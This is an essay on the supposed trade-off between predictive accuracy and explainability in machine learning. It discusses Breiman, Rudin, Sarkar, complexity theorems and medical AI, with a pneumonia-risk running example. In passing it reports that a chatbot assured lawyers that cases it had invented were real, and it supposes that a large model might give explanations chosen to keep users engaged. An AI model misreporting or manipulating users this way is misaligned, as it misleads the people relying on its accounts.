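# Accuracy versus explainability in machine learning

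## The terms of the dispute and where it began

In machine learning, a predictive model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Some models are short enough to read, while others contain thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can follow. Many researchers hold that the unreadable models predict better, so choosing a model people can understand means accepting more mistakes. Others think this is mostly untrue. The supposed conflict is called the accuracy–explainability (or accuracy–interpretability) trade-off. It matters most where a prediction helps decide who gets a hospital bed, a loan or bail.

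Take a hospital that has to decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to send home with antibiotics. It wants an estimate of each patient's risk of dying within a month, and it has two models to choose from. Both are invented, though researchers faced a real choice of this kind in the 1990s. One is a points score:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 2 |
| More than 30 breaths a minute | 2 |
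| Newly confused | 3 |
| Systolic blood pressure under 90 | 3 |
| Cancer under treatment | 2 |

A total score of 0 to 2 means a 1% risk of death, 3 to 5 means 6%, and 6 or more means 20%. A woman of 71 arrives breathing 34 times a minute, clear-headed, with a blood pressure of 125 and no cancer. She gets 2 points for age and 2 for breathing, so her total is 4 and her risk is 6%. Her doctor can do the sum at the bedside and see that new confusion would raise her score to 7 and her risk to 20%. The doctor can also see what the score leaves out, such as whether anyone at home could look after her.

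The other model is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about her record that ends in an estimate of her risk, and the model averages the 500 estimates. If each estimate takes eight questions, her result of 9% is based on 4,000 answers.

The hospital would first compare the two on predictive performance (loosely, "accuracy"), or how well a model's predictions match what happens to patients it was not trained on. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who lived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Suppose the points score has an AUC of 0.80 and the ensemble 0.83. The ensemble would then rank three more of every hundred such pairs correctly. AUC measures only ranking (a model that doubled every patient's predicted risk would keep the same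 AUC), so the hospital could not work out from this difference how many people it would send to the wrong place.

The ensemble is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known opponent of using such models in high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or owned by a company that keeps it secret. By that definition, even the points score would become a black box if its owner hid the table. When the table is public, the score is an inherently interpretable model, because its makers restricted its form so that people can follow the model's own workings. Rudin declines to define interpretability more strictly because what counts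 as readable varies with the field and the user.

### Explanations added afterwards

A hospital that prefers the ensemble can still ask for a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Three such methods come up often.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The small model's coefficients are the explanation, showing how much the predicted risk rises with breathing rate and age for patients like this one.

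SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide a prediction among the patient's features. It starts from the average prediction for all patients, adds her features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each feature's effect over every possible order. If the average risk is 5% and hers is 9%, her breathing might account for +3 percentage points, her age for +2 and her normal blood pressure for −1, for a total of +4.

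Saliency maps are used mainly for images. The usual kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels with the largest effect, so that a doctor sees a bright patch over part of an X-ray. Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of the image affect the output but not how the network uses them. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

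That example concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that no post hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make it unnecessary. She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce most of its predictions. The second model would then explain them by a feature the first doesn't use.

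The argument from perfect faithfulness is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. An exactly computed SHAP value correctly answers a narrow question about the model, and the danger is that readers will take it as the answer to a broader one. Rudin's own proposal to call many of these outputs "summaries of predictions" suits SHAP values fairly well.

The terms have no settled definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 publications by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), treats interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active step taken to make its workings clear. Other writers use the words interchangeably. The wide sense of "explainability", which covers both readable models and post hoc explanations, is convenient for following the dispute, provided the drawbacks of each are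 considered separately.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman brought the trade-off into statistics with a famous and provocative paper, *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He had worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining the statistics department at Berkeley, and had helped invent the decision-tree program CART and the random forest, which combines many trees, each trained on a randomly varied version of the data. In the paper, he divided his profession into two cultures. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of statisticians, assume that an equation of a known form, such as a linear regression, produced the data, and then estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism that produced the data as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases.

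Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers but thought that gaining accuracy meant losing interpretability. He called this the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets he compared, but the gap varied widely. In recognising letters, the forest's error rate was 3.4% and the tree's was 12.4%. In classifying diabetes patients, the rates were 24.2% and 25.3%, so choosing the tree would have sacrificed little accuracy.

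Breiman's advice was to go for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works. He also thought it was wrong to frame the matter as a choice between accuracy and interpretability, because the aim of an analysis is reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and a model that predicts badly is a poor source of it. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard readable model in medicine, reached 17.4%, and a random forest 12.3%. Judging by the regression's coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the important ones, yet a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then scrambled the values of each variable in turn, measured how much worse the forest's predictions became, and found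 that variables 12 and 17 mattered most.

In present terms, that scrambling test is a post hoc explanation, and it was useful here. Breiman also reported that a logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, though he used this result only to confirm the forest's finding. This model was simpler and more accurate than the full regression, and it closed a third of the gap between the full regression and the forest. The whole gap amounts to only about eight patients, so none of these numbers is strong evidence. Still, the black box had helped to find a more accurate readable model, which would be surprising if accuracy and explainability were simply in conflict.

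Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes a related complaint about the grades. CART grows a tree one split at a time, using rules of thumb, and never searches for the best small tree overall, which was not feasible on the computers of 1984. The B therefore applies to CART and not to decision trees as a class. Breiman's other readable models were mostly linear, and Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared only very crude simple models with very complex ones.

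Bruce Hoadley, who replied to Breiman in the same journal issue, worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company that had been selling scorecards since the 1960s that customers, lawyers and regulators could read. On one dataset, his scorecard, with 27 characteristics of each borrower, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Hoadley conceded that this might not hold for every dataset. Breiman replied that the company's method looked like an exception, and that in credit rating interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks, fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed the trees to clients. "Keeps them happy!" the manager said. This is an early example of a post hoc explanation in commercial use, and the story gives no sign that anyone checked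 whether the trees were faithful to the networks.

### A chart without numbers

Fifteen years later, in August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme on explainable AI. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability: the highest-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. The next day David Gunning, who ran the programme, showed prospective applicants a chart of this trade-off in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The chart had prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal, and the methods then in use sloped down from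 deep learning, the most accurate, to decision trees, the most explainable.

The chart's axes had no units or numbers. It named no dataset or task, and the positions of the methods did not come from an experiment. Gunning labelled the slide "notional", and he and Aha used the same word when they reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019. They also presented the slope as something to overcome. The programme funded deep networks with more explainable features, better interpretable models, and methods such as LIME that infer an explanation from a black box's behaviour.

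Some writers repeated the idea without the qualification. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for example, state as a fact that performance and transparency trade off against each other. Rudin calls the chart an example of blind belief in a myth. Besides pointing out the missing quantities, she asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. She also objects that the chart implies each method is tried once on a fixed dataset, whereas in practice people look at a model, find mistakes in the data, and fit it again. When her team was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models and repairing the data brought much larger gains. This is one project, reported by someone with a position to defend, but the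 chart is not based on any real project.

### Three questions and two costs

Much of the argument since then has conflated three questions: whether a trade-off exists, how large it is, and whether it is worth making.

Whether one exists can be put exactly, as Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, does. Let H be all the models that a team could choose from, L(h) the error of a model h, and h* the model with the smallest error. The accurate models are those for which

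L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where ε is a small margin of extra error. Insisting on interpretability limits the team to a subset of H. The best model in a subset can never beat the best model in the whole of H, which is probably why the trade-off strikes so many people as obvious. But it can equal it, or come within ε of it. A trade-off arises only if no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. The answer therefore depends on ε. If the hospital regards 0.05 of AUC as negligible, it has no trade-off to worry about; if it draws the line at 0.01, it has one, at least until somebody finds a better points score. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the trade-off is real.

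The accuracy gap must be measured separately for each problem, as the error of the best interpretable model minus the error of h*. On Breiman's ten datasets, the gap between a single decision tree and a random forest ranged from less than a tenth of a percentage point to almost eleven points. Rudin expects almost no gap on tables of noisy data, such as medical or criminal records, but accepts that complex neural networks dominate in images and language. A half-hearted attempt to build a good interpretable model makes the gap look larger than it is.

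Statistics can't determine whether an explainable model is worth a loss of accuracy. Ranking three more pairs in a hundred correctly might save lives, or it might make no difference if doctors ignore a number they can't check. Fazelpour warns against treating a loss of accuracy in the model as an equal loss in the decision, because a doctor makes the decision using the model, and a slightly less accurate model could lead to better decisions if its users can tell when it is wrong. Liam McCoy and colleagues argued in 2022 that medicine should settle such questions by testing how a model affects patients, whether or not anyone can explain it.

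The word "explainability" also covers two approaches with different drawbacks. A hospital that picks the points score loses predictive performance, 0.03 of AUC in the invented case. If it keeps the ensemble and adds LIME or SHAP, it loses none, because these methods leave the model unchanged. Fazelpour notes that the accuracy trade-off does not arise for explanations of this kind, although a demand for some particular insight, such as a trustworthy margin of error on each prediction, can still push a team towards simpler models. With LIME or SHAP, the hospital instead risks its doctors believing an unfaithful explanation, and, as Rudin points out, it has two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

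So the phrase "accuracy versus explainability" describes the choice of a simpler model but doesn't fit the explained ensemble well. With the ensemble, the explanation is in doubt, and the doubt should grow with the complexity of the model being explained. Advait Sarkar took this to its extreme in 2022, arguing that explanations may never catch up with the models, and that this matters less than it seems.

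## Sarkar's argument that explanation falls behind as models grow

In the workshop paper *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) concludes that "it probably is". Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, studies how people use computers. The paper is a short, partly playful essay with no experiments. Its premise is that neural networks perform better as they gain parameters, the values adjusted during training. Sarkar expected networks to approach "brain-scale", a complexity comparable to that of human behaviour, and asked what explanations people could then hope for.

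### How explanations compress

Sarkar's argument starts with explanations of single predictions, such as why a model put one patient's risk of death at 9%. Such an explanation translates a computation into terms a doctor can use, and also shortens it. Sarkar cites a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues for the finding that too much information overwhelms people. If a usable explanation has a maximum length but a model has no maximum size, the ratio of model size to explanation length grows with the model. Pictures can convey more than words for the same effort, but the ratio still grows for any one form of explanation. Shortening also loses information, so nobody could rebuild the computation from the explanation. Keeping everything would require a complete list of the parameters and of the values inside the network as it processed the input.

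*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) illustrates the scale. A person reading nonstop at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits of English text in a year. A network with a billion parameters, small for 2026, takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format, equivalent to four years of such reading. At the same number of bits per word, a one-page explanation of 250 words holds about 8,000 bits, so the network is two million times as large. For a network with a hundred billion parameters, the ratio is 200 million.

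Sarkar infers that explanations of larger models must lose more detail and "become further removed from the underlying prediction". But a full list of a model's parameters may contain far more than someone needs to know to understand its predictions. If the hospital's ensemble averaged 1,000 trees instead of 500, there would be twice as many trees to list, but hardly any patient's predicted risk would change. Sarkar himself mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match it if trained alone. If that is right, some of what an explanation leaves out contributed nothing to the prediction.

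### How people explain themselves

Sarkar looks at explanations between people to see what explanations of brain-scale models might be like. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, and people know little about the causes of their own behaviour. They also explain themselves for a purpose, perhaps to persuade or to excuse. He doubts that machine explanations can be neutral either, since somebody has to choose the mathematical definition of an explanation, a choice he considers political. A very large model might learn to give whatever explanations keep its users engaged. He therefore expects satisfactory explanations for some predictions but not others.

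Human explanations nevertheless work well enough most of the time. For example, an employee might explain that he is late because the bus was cancelled, or a boy might tell his mother that he ate his brother's dessert because his brother had stolen a sausage from him. "Because I was hungry" would also be true, but it would not answer the mother, who wants to know why the boy did not keep to the arrangement of one dessert each. Sarkar draws here on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with what someone expected, select a few causes from many, and allow for what the listener already believes. Users of a brain-scale model would need some way to tell it which of the countless possible explanations they want.

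These examples count against the compression argument. The employee's sentence leaves out nearly everything that happened in the employee's brain and in the city that morning, yet it tells the manager everything the manager wanted to know. An explanation's worth therefore depends less on how much detail it omits than on whether that detail would have changed the answer to the question. The manager can also check the explanation by calling the bus company. A doctor who reads that a patient's breathing rate added three percentage points to the patient's risk needs a comparable check, and Sarkar does not supply one.

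### Access to the weights and the data

Engineers can inspect a network in a way they cannot inspect a colleague's mind, by rerunning any decision and recording every number along the way. Sarkar thinks this helps less than one would expect, and borrows two comparisons from physics. Newton's equations fully describe three bodies attracting one another, but no general formula gives their future positions, so physicists have to calculate them step by step and can explain the result only through those steps. The second comparison is flowing water, which engineers model with equations that ignore its molecules. So knowing all the parts of a system may not be enough to explain it, and may not be necessary either. LIME, for instance, explains a model's predictions without using its internals. The second comparison gives more reason for hope than Sarkar suggests, because the equations for fluids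 are short and accurate even though a glass of water contains an astronomical number of molecules. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether large networks can also be described briefly and accurately at some level.

The data used to train a network are no easier to inspect. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures used to train image classifiers, for years included photographs of people labelled with slurs and words such as "loser". At 30 seconds a picture, one person working eight hours every day would need about 40 years to check every label. A team of fifty would need 292 days. Sarkar estimates that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, was trained on 245 billion words. Reading them at 350 words a minute for eight hours a day would take one person about 4,000 years. Companies may also withhold or destroy the data. An explanation then has to leave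 out where the model's behaviour came from, which Sarkar compares to explaining a river's course without mentioning the valley.

Sarkar shows that no one can check every item, but inspectors can take samples, which addresses the worry about common faults but not rare ones. One person could check 1,000 random ImageNet pictures in little more than a day's work. That sample would almost certainly include a fault that affects one picture in 100, but would have a 99% chance of missing one that affects one in 100,000. The offensive labels covered hundreds of the 14 million pictures, and researchers found them only when they went looking for them.

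### Usefulness without explanation

Sarkar also argues that it may not matter much if explanation falls behind. People usually build a model before anyone invents a way to explain it, and the model may be useful in the meantime. It may be useful even when it is wrong, by which Sarkar means that it assumes things that do not exist or rules out things that do. For example, astronomers accurately predicted the planets' positions for centuries with an Earth-centred model that used epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger circles.

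Epicycles are an odd example for Sarkar to choose, because they came with an explanation. They show that a wrong model can predict well, but also that a false explanation can satisfy people for centuries. His other example fits better. An office worker writes a small program to correct the spelling in a document. It mishandles specialist terms, but she doesn't mind, because she can see those mistakes and fix them by hand. A doctor with a pneumonia patient can't check a prediction this way, because the patient's outcome won't show whether 9% was the right estimate.

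Explanations also cost money. Programmers have to write the software, and running it uses computation and energy. Cloud companies charge by the amount of computation, so explanations could become something that only richer customers buy. Sarkar concedes that going without them may be worse than paying for them, but points out that most technology serves mundane purposes. He cites interviews and diary studies from 2012 in which people who used media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted them explained.

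Sarkar concedes that explanation matters for self-driving cars, predictions of reoffending and the diagnosis of disease, where "the costs of errors are high, and therefore explanation is key". He thinks people romanticise these cases and forget the humdrum majority, but his reassurance covers only low-stakes uses. In high-stakes uses, his argument implies that people need good explanations, which large models make hard to get. He adds that companies may put the same general model to both kinds of use, so a cheap, unexplained model chosen for trivial tasks could end up in a hospital.

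### Five stages of grief

Sarkar predicts an "explainability crisis", the point at which people want more explanation of machines than they can get. He sorts responses to it into Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief, though he notes that psychiatrists now consider her scheme outdated.

Sarkar places Breiman and Rudin under denial. Anger, or passion, includes Ronald Baecker, who would keep AI out of risky applications, and critics of biased systems, including Kate Crawford and Timnit Gebru. The bargainers build simpler models or force a network to work through concepts that people recognise. Sarkar also counts the European "right to explanation" as bargaining by lawmakers. His examples of depression are striking gig workers who demand that companies explain their algorithms, and a newspaper columnist who wanted someone to switch social media off. Those who accept the situation give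 up on guaranteed explanations. Some build additional models to generate commentary on the first, and others give users more control over what a system does.

Sarkar's charge that Breiman and Rudin deny the trade-off fits neither of them well. According to Sarkar, Breiman held that there can be no trade-off because a more accurate model is more informative. Sarkar reasonably answers that a model can be informative without being explainable, since otherwise nobody would look for interpretable ones. But Breiman affirmed the trade-off in his "Occam dilemma". Against Rudin, Sarkar says it is not clear that careful design can always produce an interpretable model of equal accuracy. Rudin does not claim that it always can, especially not for images and language. Sarkar also lists one of Rudin's own projects, a points score for sleep apnoea, among the bargains.

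The compression argument also doesn't apply to Rudin's position, because a hospital that uses a five-line points score has nothing to compress. The argument applies only once somebody has chosen a large model, and Sarkar bases that choice on the general success of large networks, without comparing models on any particular task. The grief framing is loaded for the same reason. Grief is a response to something that nobody can undo, so the framing makes anyone who disputes that the race is lost seem to be in denial. One reviewer of an earlier draft was not entirely convinced that Sarkar's remedies for high-risk uses would be effective, and Sarkar includes the remark and replies that grief leaves people unsatisfied.

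### What the complexity theorems prove

Since 2022, mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to make the compression step exact. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The digits "01" repeated a million times have low complexity, because one line of code prints them. Two million random coin tosses have a complexity of about two million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them.

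Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this to models. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model f for every input. An explanation g is a simpler function that approximates f. The theorem states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the type of computer, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that g matched f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

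The theorem is very nearly true by definition. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that matches f everywhere, so any shorter program must differ from f somewhere. The theorem does not limit how many inputs the two disagree on, or by how much. An explanation that matched the hospital's ensemble for every patient up to the age of 110, but was off by a tenth of a percentage point for a hypothetical patient of 140, would count as a failure. The theorem also does not refer to a model's size. A short program might compute the same function as a network with a hundred billion parameters, and there is no general procedure for finding out whether one does.

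Rao then makes a stronger claim about a function that assigns a random yes or no to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so that the full table of answers is 2ⁿ bits long. According to Rao, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is almost always wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because an explanation that listed the first 90% of the answers and gave "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about 5%. The counting in the proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. Even when corrected, the result has little bearing on useful models, which predict well because they capture regularities that a random function lacks.

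A single prediction is easier to explain because the explanation has to match the model only on similar inputs. Rao shows that the smallest possible error of such an explanation is never larger than that of one covering all inputs. If the range of similar inputs is so small that the output hardly varies, a single number describes the model there. "Patients like this one have a risk of about 9%" would be short and accurate, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it. Length and error together therefore do not capture what people want from an explanation.

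The theorem in Suzuki and Wang has more content, because it brings in how well the model performs. Leaving out small terms, it reads

−log Q(y|x) + |e| ≥ C(y|x).

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the right output y for the input x, so the first term is small when the model does well. |e| is the length of a completely faithful explanation of how the model behaves on x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. If the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. This supports Sarkar's argument for models that write essays or draw pictures, but not for models that answer yes or no. A very short program can print "yes", so C(y|x) is tiny and the inequality holds however short the explanation is. Predicting whether a patient will die is a yes-or-no task, so the theorem does not rule out a short explanation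 of the prediction. The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Explanations that are false in detail

The philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanation that must be wrong somewhere can still help people understand. He was answering Rudin and others who hold that post hoc explanations are mere rationalisations, but his answer applies equally to lossy compression. He grants that the small linear model LIME builds does not compute what the black box computes, and that the two sometimes disagree, but he denies that it therefore gives little understanding, because scientists often learn from false models.

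The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, quantity n and temperature T through a constant R. It falsely assumes that molecules never interact, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate. But a student who learns the simple law can still partly understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Biologists make even less realistic assumptions to explain why vampire bats feed blood to others that have failed to find any. Their model has an infinite population that reproduces asexually, to isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours.

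Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They keep a model simple, show which factors do not matter, and draw attention to one pattern among many. He finds the same features in LIME. Its inventors applied it to a classifier that told wolves from huskies. LIME's linear model misdescribed the classifier's calculations but correctly showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background.

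The gas law is a good counterexample to the idea that explanations must get worse as systems grow. A roomful of air has far more molecules than a balloonful, and the law works equally well for both. But physicists know when the law breaks down, for instance at high pressure, and users of LIME seldom know when LIME does. Fleisher acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features mattered and that successful uses may be rare at present. He argues that such methods can provide understanding but leaves open how often they do.

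Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not a fault and asks which falsehoods are harmless. In 2021 the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed it. Sullivan adopts an account of idealisation on which an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

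She considers several ways to test this. One is to require the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input, which Rao's theorem rules out if the explanation is much simpler than the black box. Another is to remove the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation and see whether the black box still makes the same decision. If an explanation of the 9% risk leaves out the patient's blood pressure, the ensemble should still give about 9% without it. A short explanation can pass this test, however large the model. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had used this test, but judged that LIME and SHAP would often fail it, partly because other researchers had made both methods hide the feature a model relied on most.

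### Sarkar's later work

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a chatbot's explanation of its answer does not reflect how the model produced that answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates more text in the usual way, without consulting any record of the earlier computation. Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it describes. Two New York lawyers encountered this problem when they asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented for them were real, and it assured them that they were.

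Sarkar holds that a model without access to its own workings cannot, even in theory, report on them. That goes a little too far, because the same network, given the earlier conversation, may repeat some of the same steps, and its account could then be partly right. *Mind the Gap* reports that, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but the reasoning people perceived differed from the model's actual reasoning. In *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to alter an input just enough to change their own prediction. The alterations typically did change it, but one that rewrites most of the input does little to show what the decision depended on, and Mayne and colleagues judge such explanations unreliable.

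Sarkar's practical advice has also moved away from trying to explain ever-larger models. People mostly want to know whether an output is correct and how to fix it if not, and an account of how the model works may only confuse them. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does. How hard that is to work out depends on the formula's length, not on the size of the network that produced it. This approach works for outputs that people can check directly, such as formulas or citations. A doctor can't check a predicted risk of 9% just by looking at it, so one who cannot follow the model has to rely on how accurate its predictions have been for other patients.

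## McCoy and colleagues' argument for testing medical AI over explaining it

Medicine already depends heavily on track records of this kind. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used that fact to defend black-box AI. He argued that ordinary medical decisions are often just as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" as these systems, which critics had faulted for containing no theory of disease, picking up associations instead of causes, and reaching conclusions nobody can follow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

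London thinks people who insist on explanations have taken their idea of an expert from fields such as structural engineering. An engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers understand nearly everything that affects it. Doctors know far less about the body, and they have done harm by acting on theories that sounded right. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of protecting them. The organisers stopped the trial early because more people were developing cancer and dying in this group than in the comparison group.

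Even when good trials exist, a patient often differs from the participants, perhaps in age or other illnesses, so the doctor has to use judgement to adjust for the difference. London compares this judgement to an opaque model, stored in "the neural network in the clinician's head". Doctors can give reasons for a decision afterwards, but several different explanations may fit it equally well. London thinks software has one advantage here, because its accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's.

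London wanted regulators to approve each black-box system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would first test a system on several sets of data, then run trials comparing it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. They would keep checking its accuracy once it was in use.

### What a less accurate model costs

London also argued that choosing a less accurate model harms patients. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It can use a black box that flags 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) or a readable model that flags 87%. Both models clear 95% of the healthy people (their specificity).

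| Result per 10,000 people screened | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 87 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 13 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 495 |

With the readable model, the service would miss three more ill people in every 10,000, or 300 in a million. They would be missed for the sake of readability that might never benefit anyone. London wrote that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show that other benefits outweigh such risks.

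That is a harsh phrase for a fairly careful claim, since London objects to a blanket preference without evidence. In this example, a fairly small benefit from readability could close the gap. The two models would be level if doctors' understanding of the readable model helped them spot three of the 13 people it missed. The comparison would also change if the readable model had a specificity of 96%, because it would then spare 99 healthy people a follow-up test. Whether that was worth three missed cases would depend on the disease and the test. Where a readable model performs as well as the black box, as Rudin expects for most medical records, the argument does not apply.

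London also doubts that readable models are safer. Someone who can follow every step may mistake the associations for causes and use the model for a task that nobody has tested it on. He discusses a case that many people cite in favour of readable models, a pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. He points out that the rating was correct as a forecast of who would die under usual care and wrong only as a guide to who needed that care.

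### Explanation as a kind of mechanistic reasoning

In a 2022 commentary in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Liam McCoy and four colleagues similarly argued that medical AI can be evidence-based without being explainable. Evidence-based medicine means choosing treatments by the best available evidence. It gives most weight to randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, so a difference in outcomes between the groups probably comes from the treatment. It gives less weight to mechanistic reasoning, which uses what scientists know about the body to infer that a treatment should work.

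Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote McCoy and colleagues at length in their review of the dispute, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. McCoy and colleagues list treatments that work for partly or wholly unknown reasons, including paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants, and gastric bypass surgery for obesity. Like London, they add that clinical judgement is also hard to explain. They argue that if medicine accepts all of these because they do well in practice, it can accept an unexplained model if it does too.

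McCoy and colleagues then compare explaining a model to reasoning about how a drug works. Such reasoning has a poor record when doctors rely on it alone. For example, an irregular heartbeat after a heart attack is a warning sign of sudden death, so it seemed sensible to give patients drugs that suppress it, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. An explanation of a model's output could be just as plausible and misleading. McCoy and colleagues also point out that any summary of millions of parameters has to leave out a great deal.

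The weight that mechanisms deserve as medical evidence is disputed. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, notes that the dominant rankings of medical evidence omit mechanisms, while philosophers of science have insisted that claims about treatments require them. Howick defends reasoning from mechanisms with qualifications, as the title indicates.

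The comparison between explanations and mechanisms is also rather loose. A pharmacologist who discovers how lithium acts learns something about the brain, while someone who discovers why the ensemble of trees gave a pneumonia patient a 9% risk of death learns about the ensemble and perhaps nothing about pneumonia. But both discoveries can convince people that something works before anyone has tested it, which is the danger McCoy and colleagues have in mind.

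McCoy and colleagues conclude that explainability is worth having when it improves a model's performance or helps people to trust and control it, but that it is "not a critical end in and of itself". In their view, medicine exists to relieve suffering and promote health, and working out mechanisms comes second.

McCoy and colleagues do not call explanations useless. They describe the pneumonia model's rating of asthmatics as an error, whereas London had defended it as a correct forecast, and they say only that trade-offs between accuracy and explainability "may arise". Their argument also does not justify using untested models, because an untested black box has neither an explanation nor test results to support it. They called on researchers to develop robust ways of evaluating opaque systems, which suggests that they did not consider the existing ones good enough. Their thesis is about evidence,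 and patients may want explanations for other reasons, such as fairness or the chance to contest a decision.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes London's position as a consistency argument that medicine should hold AI to the same standards of evidence as its other interventions, and should therefore tolerate the same kinds of opacity. This works only if testing an AI model is about as informative for doctors as testing a drug, which Grote doubts. Doctors commonly assume that a drug will have much the same effect in their own hospital as in the trial, but a model's performance can fall sharply even between two hospitals in one city because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In Thailand, for instance, a model that had outperformed specialists during development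 could not grade many eye photographs because of poor lighting.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which outsiders can judge if developers document their work openly. They add that a model with explanations can fail just as badly in a new place, and that doctors can check whether the training data included patients like their own. Checking for similar patients would not have revealed the bad lighting in Thailand, but external validation would have, because it tests a model on data from places or times other than those its makers used.

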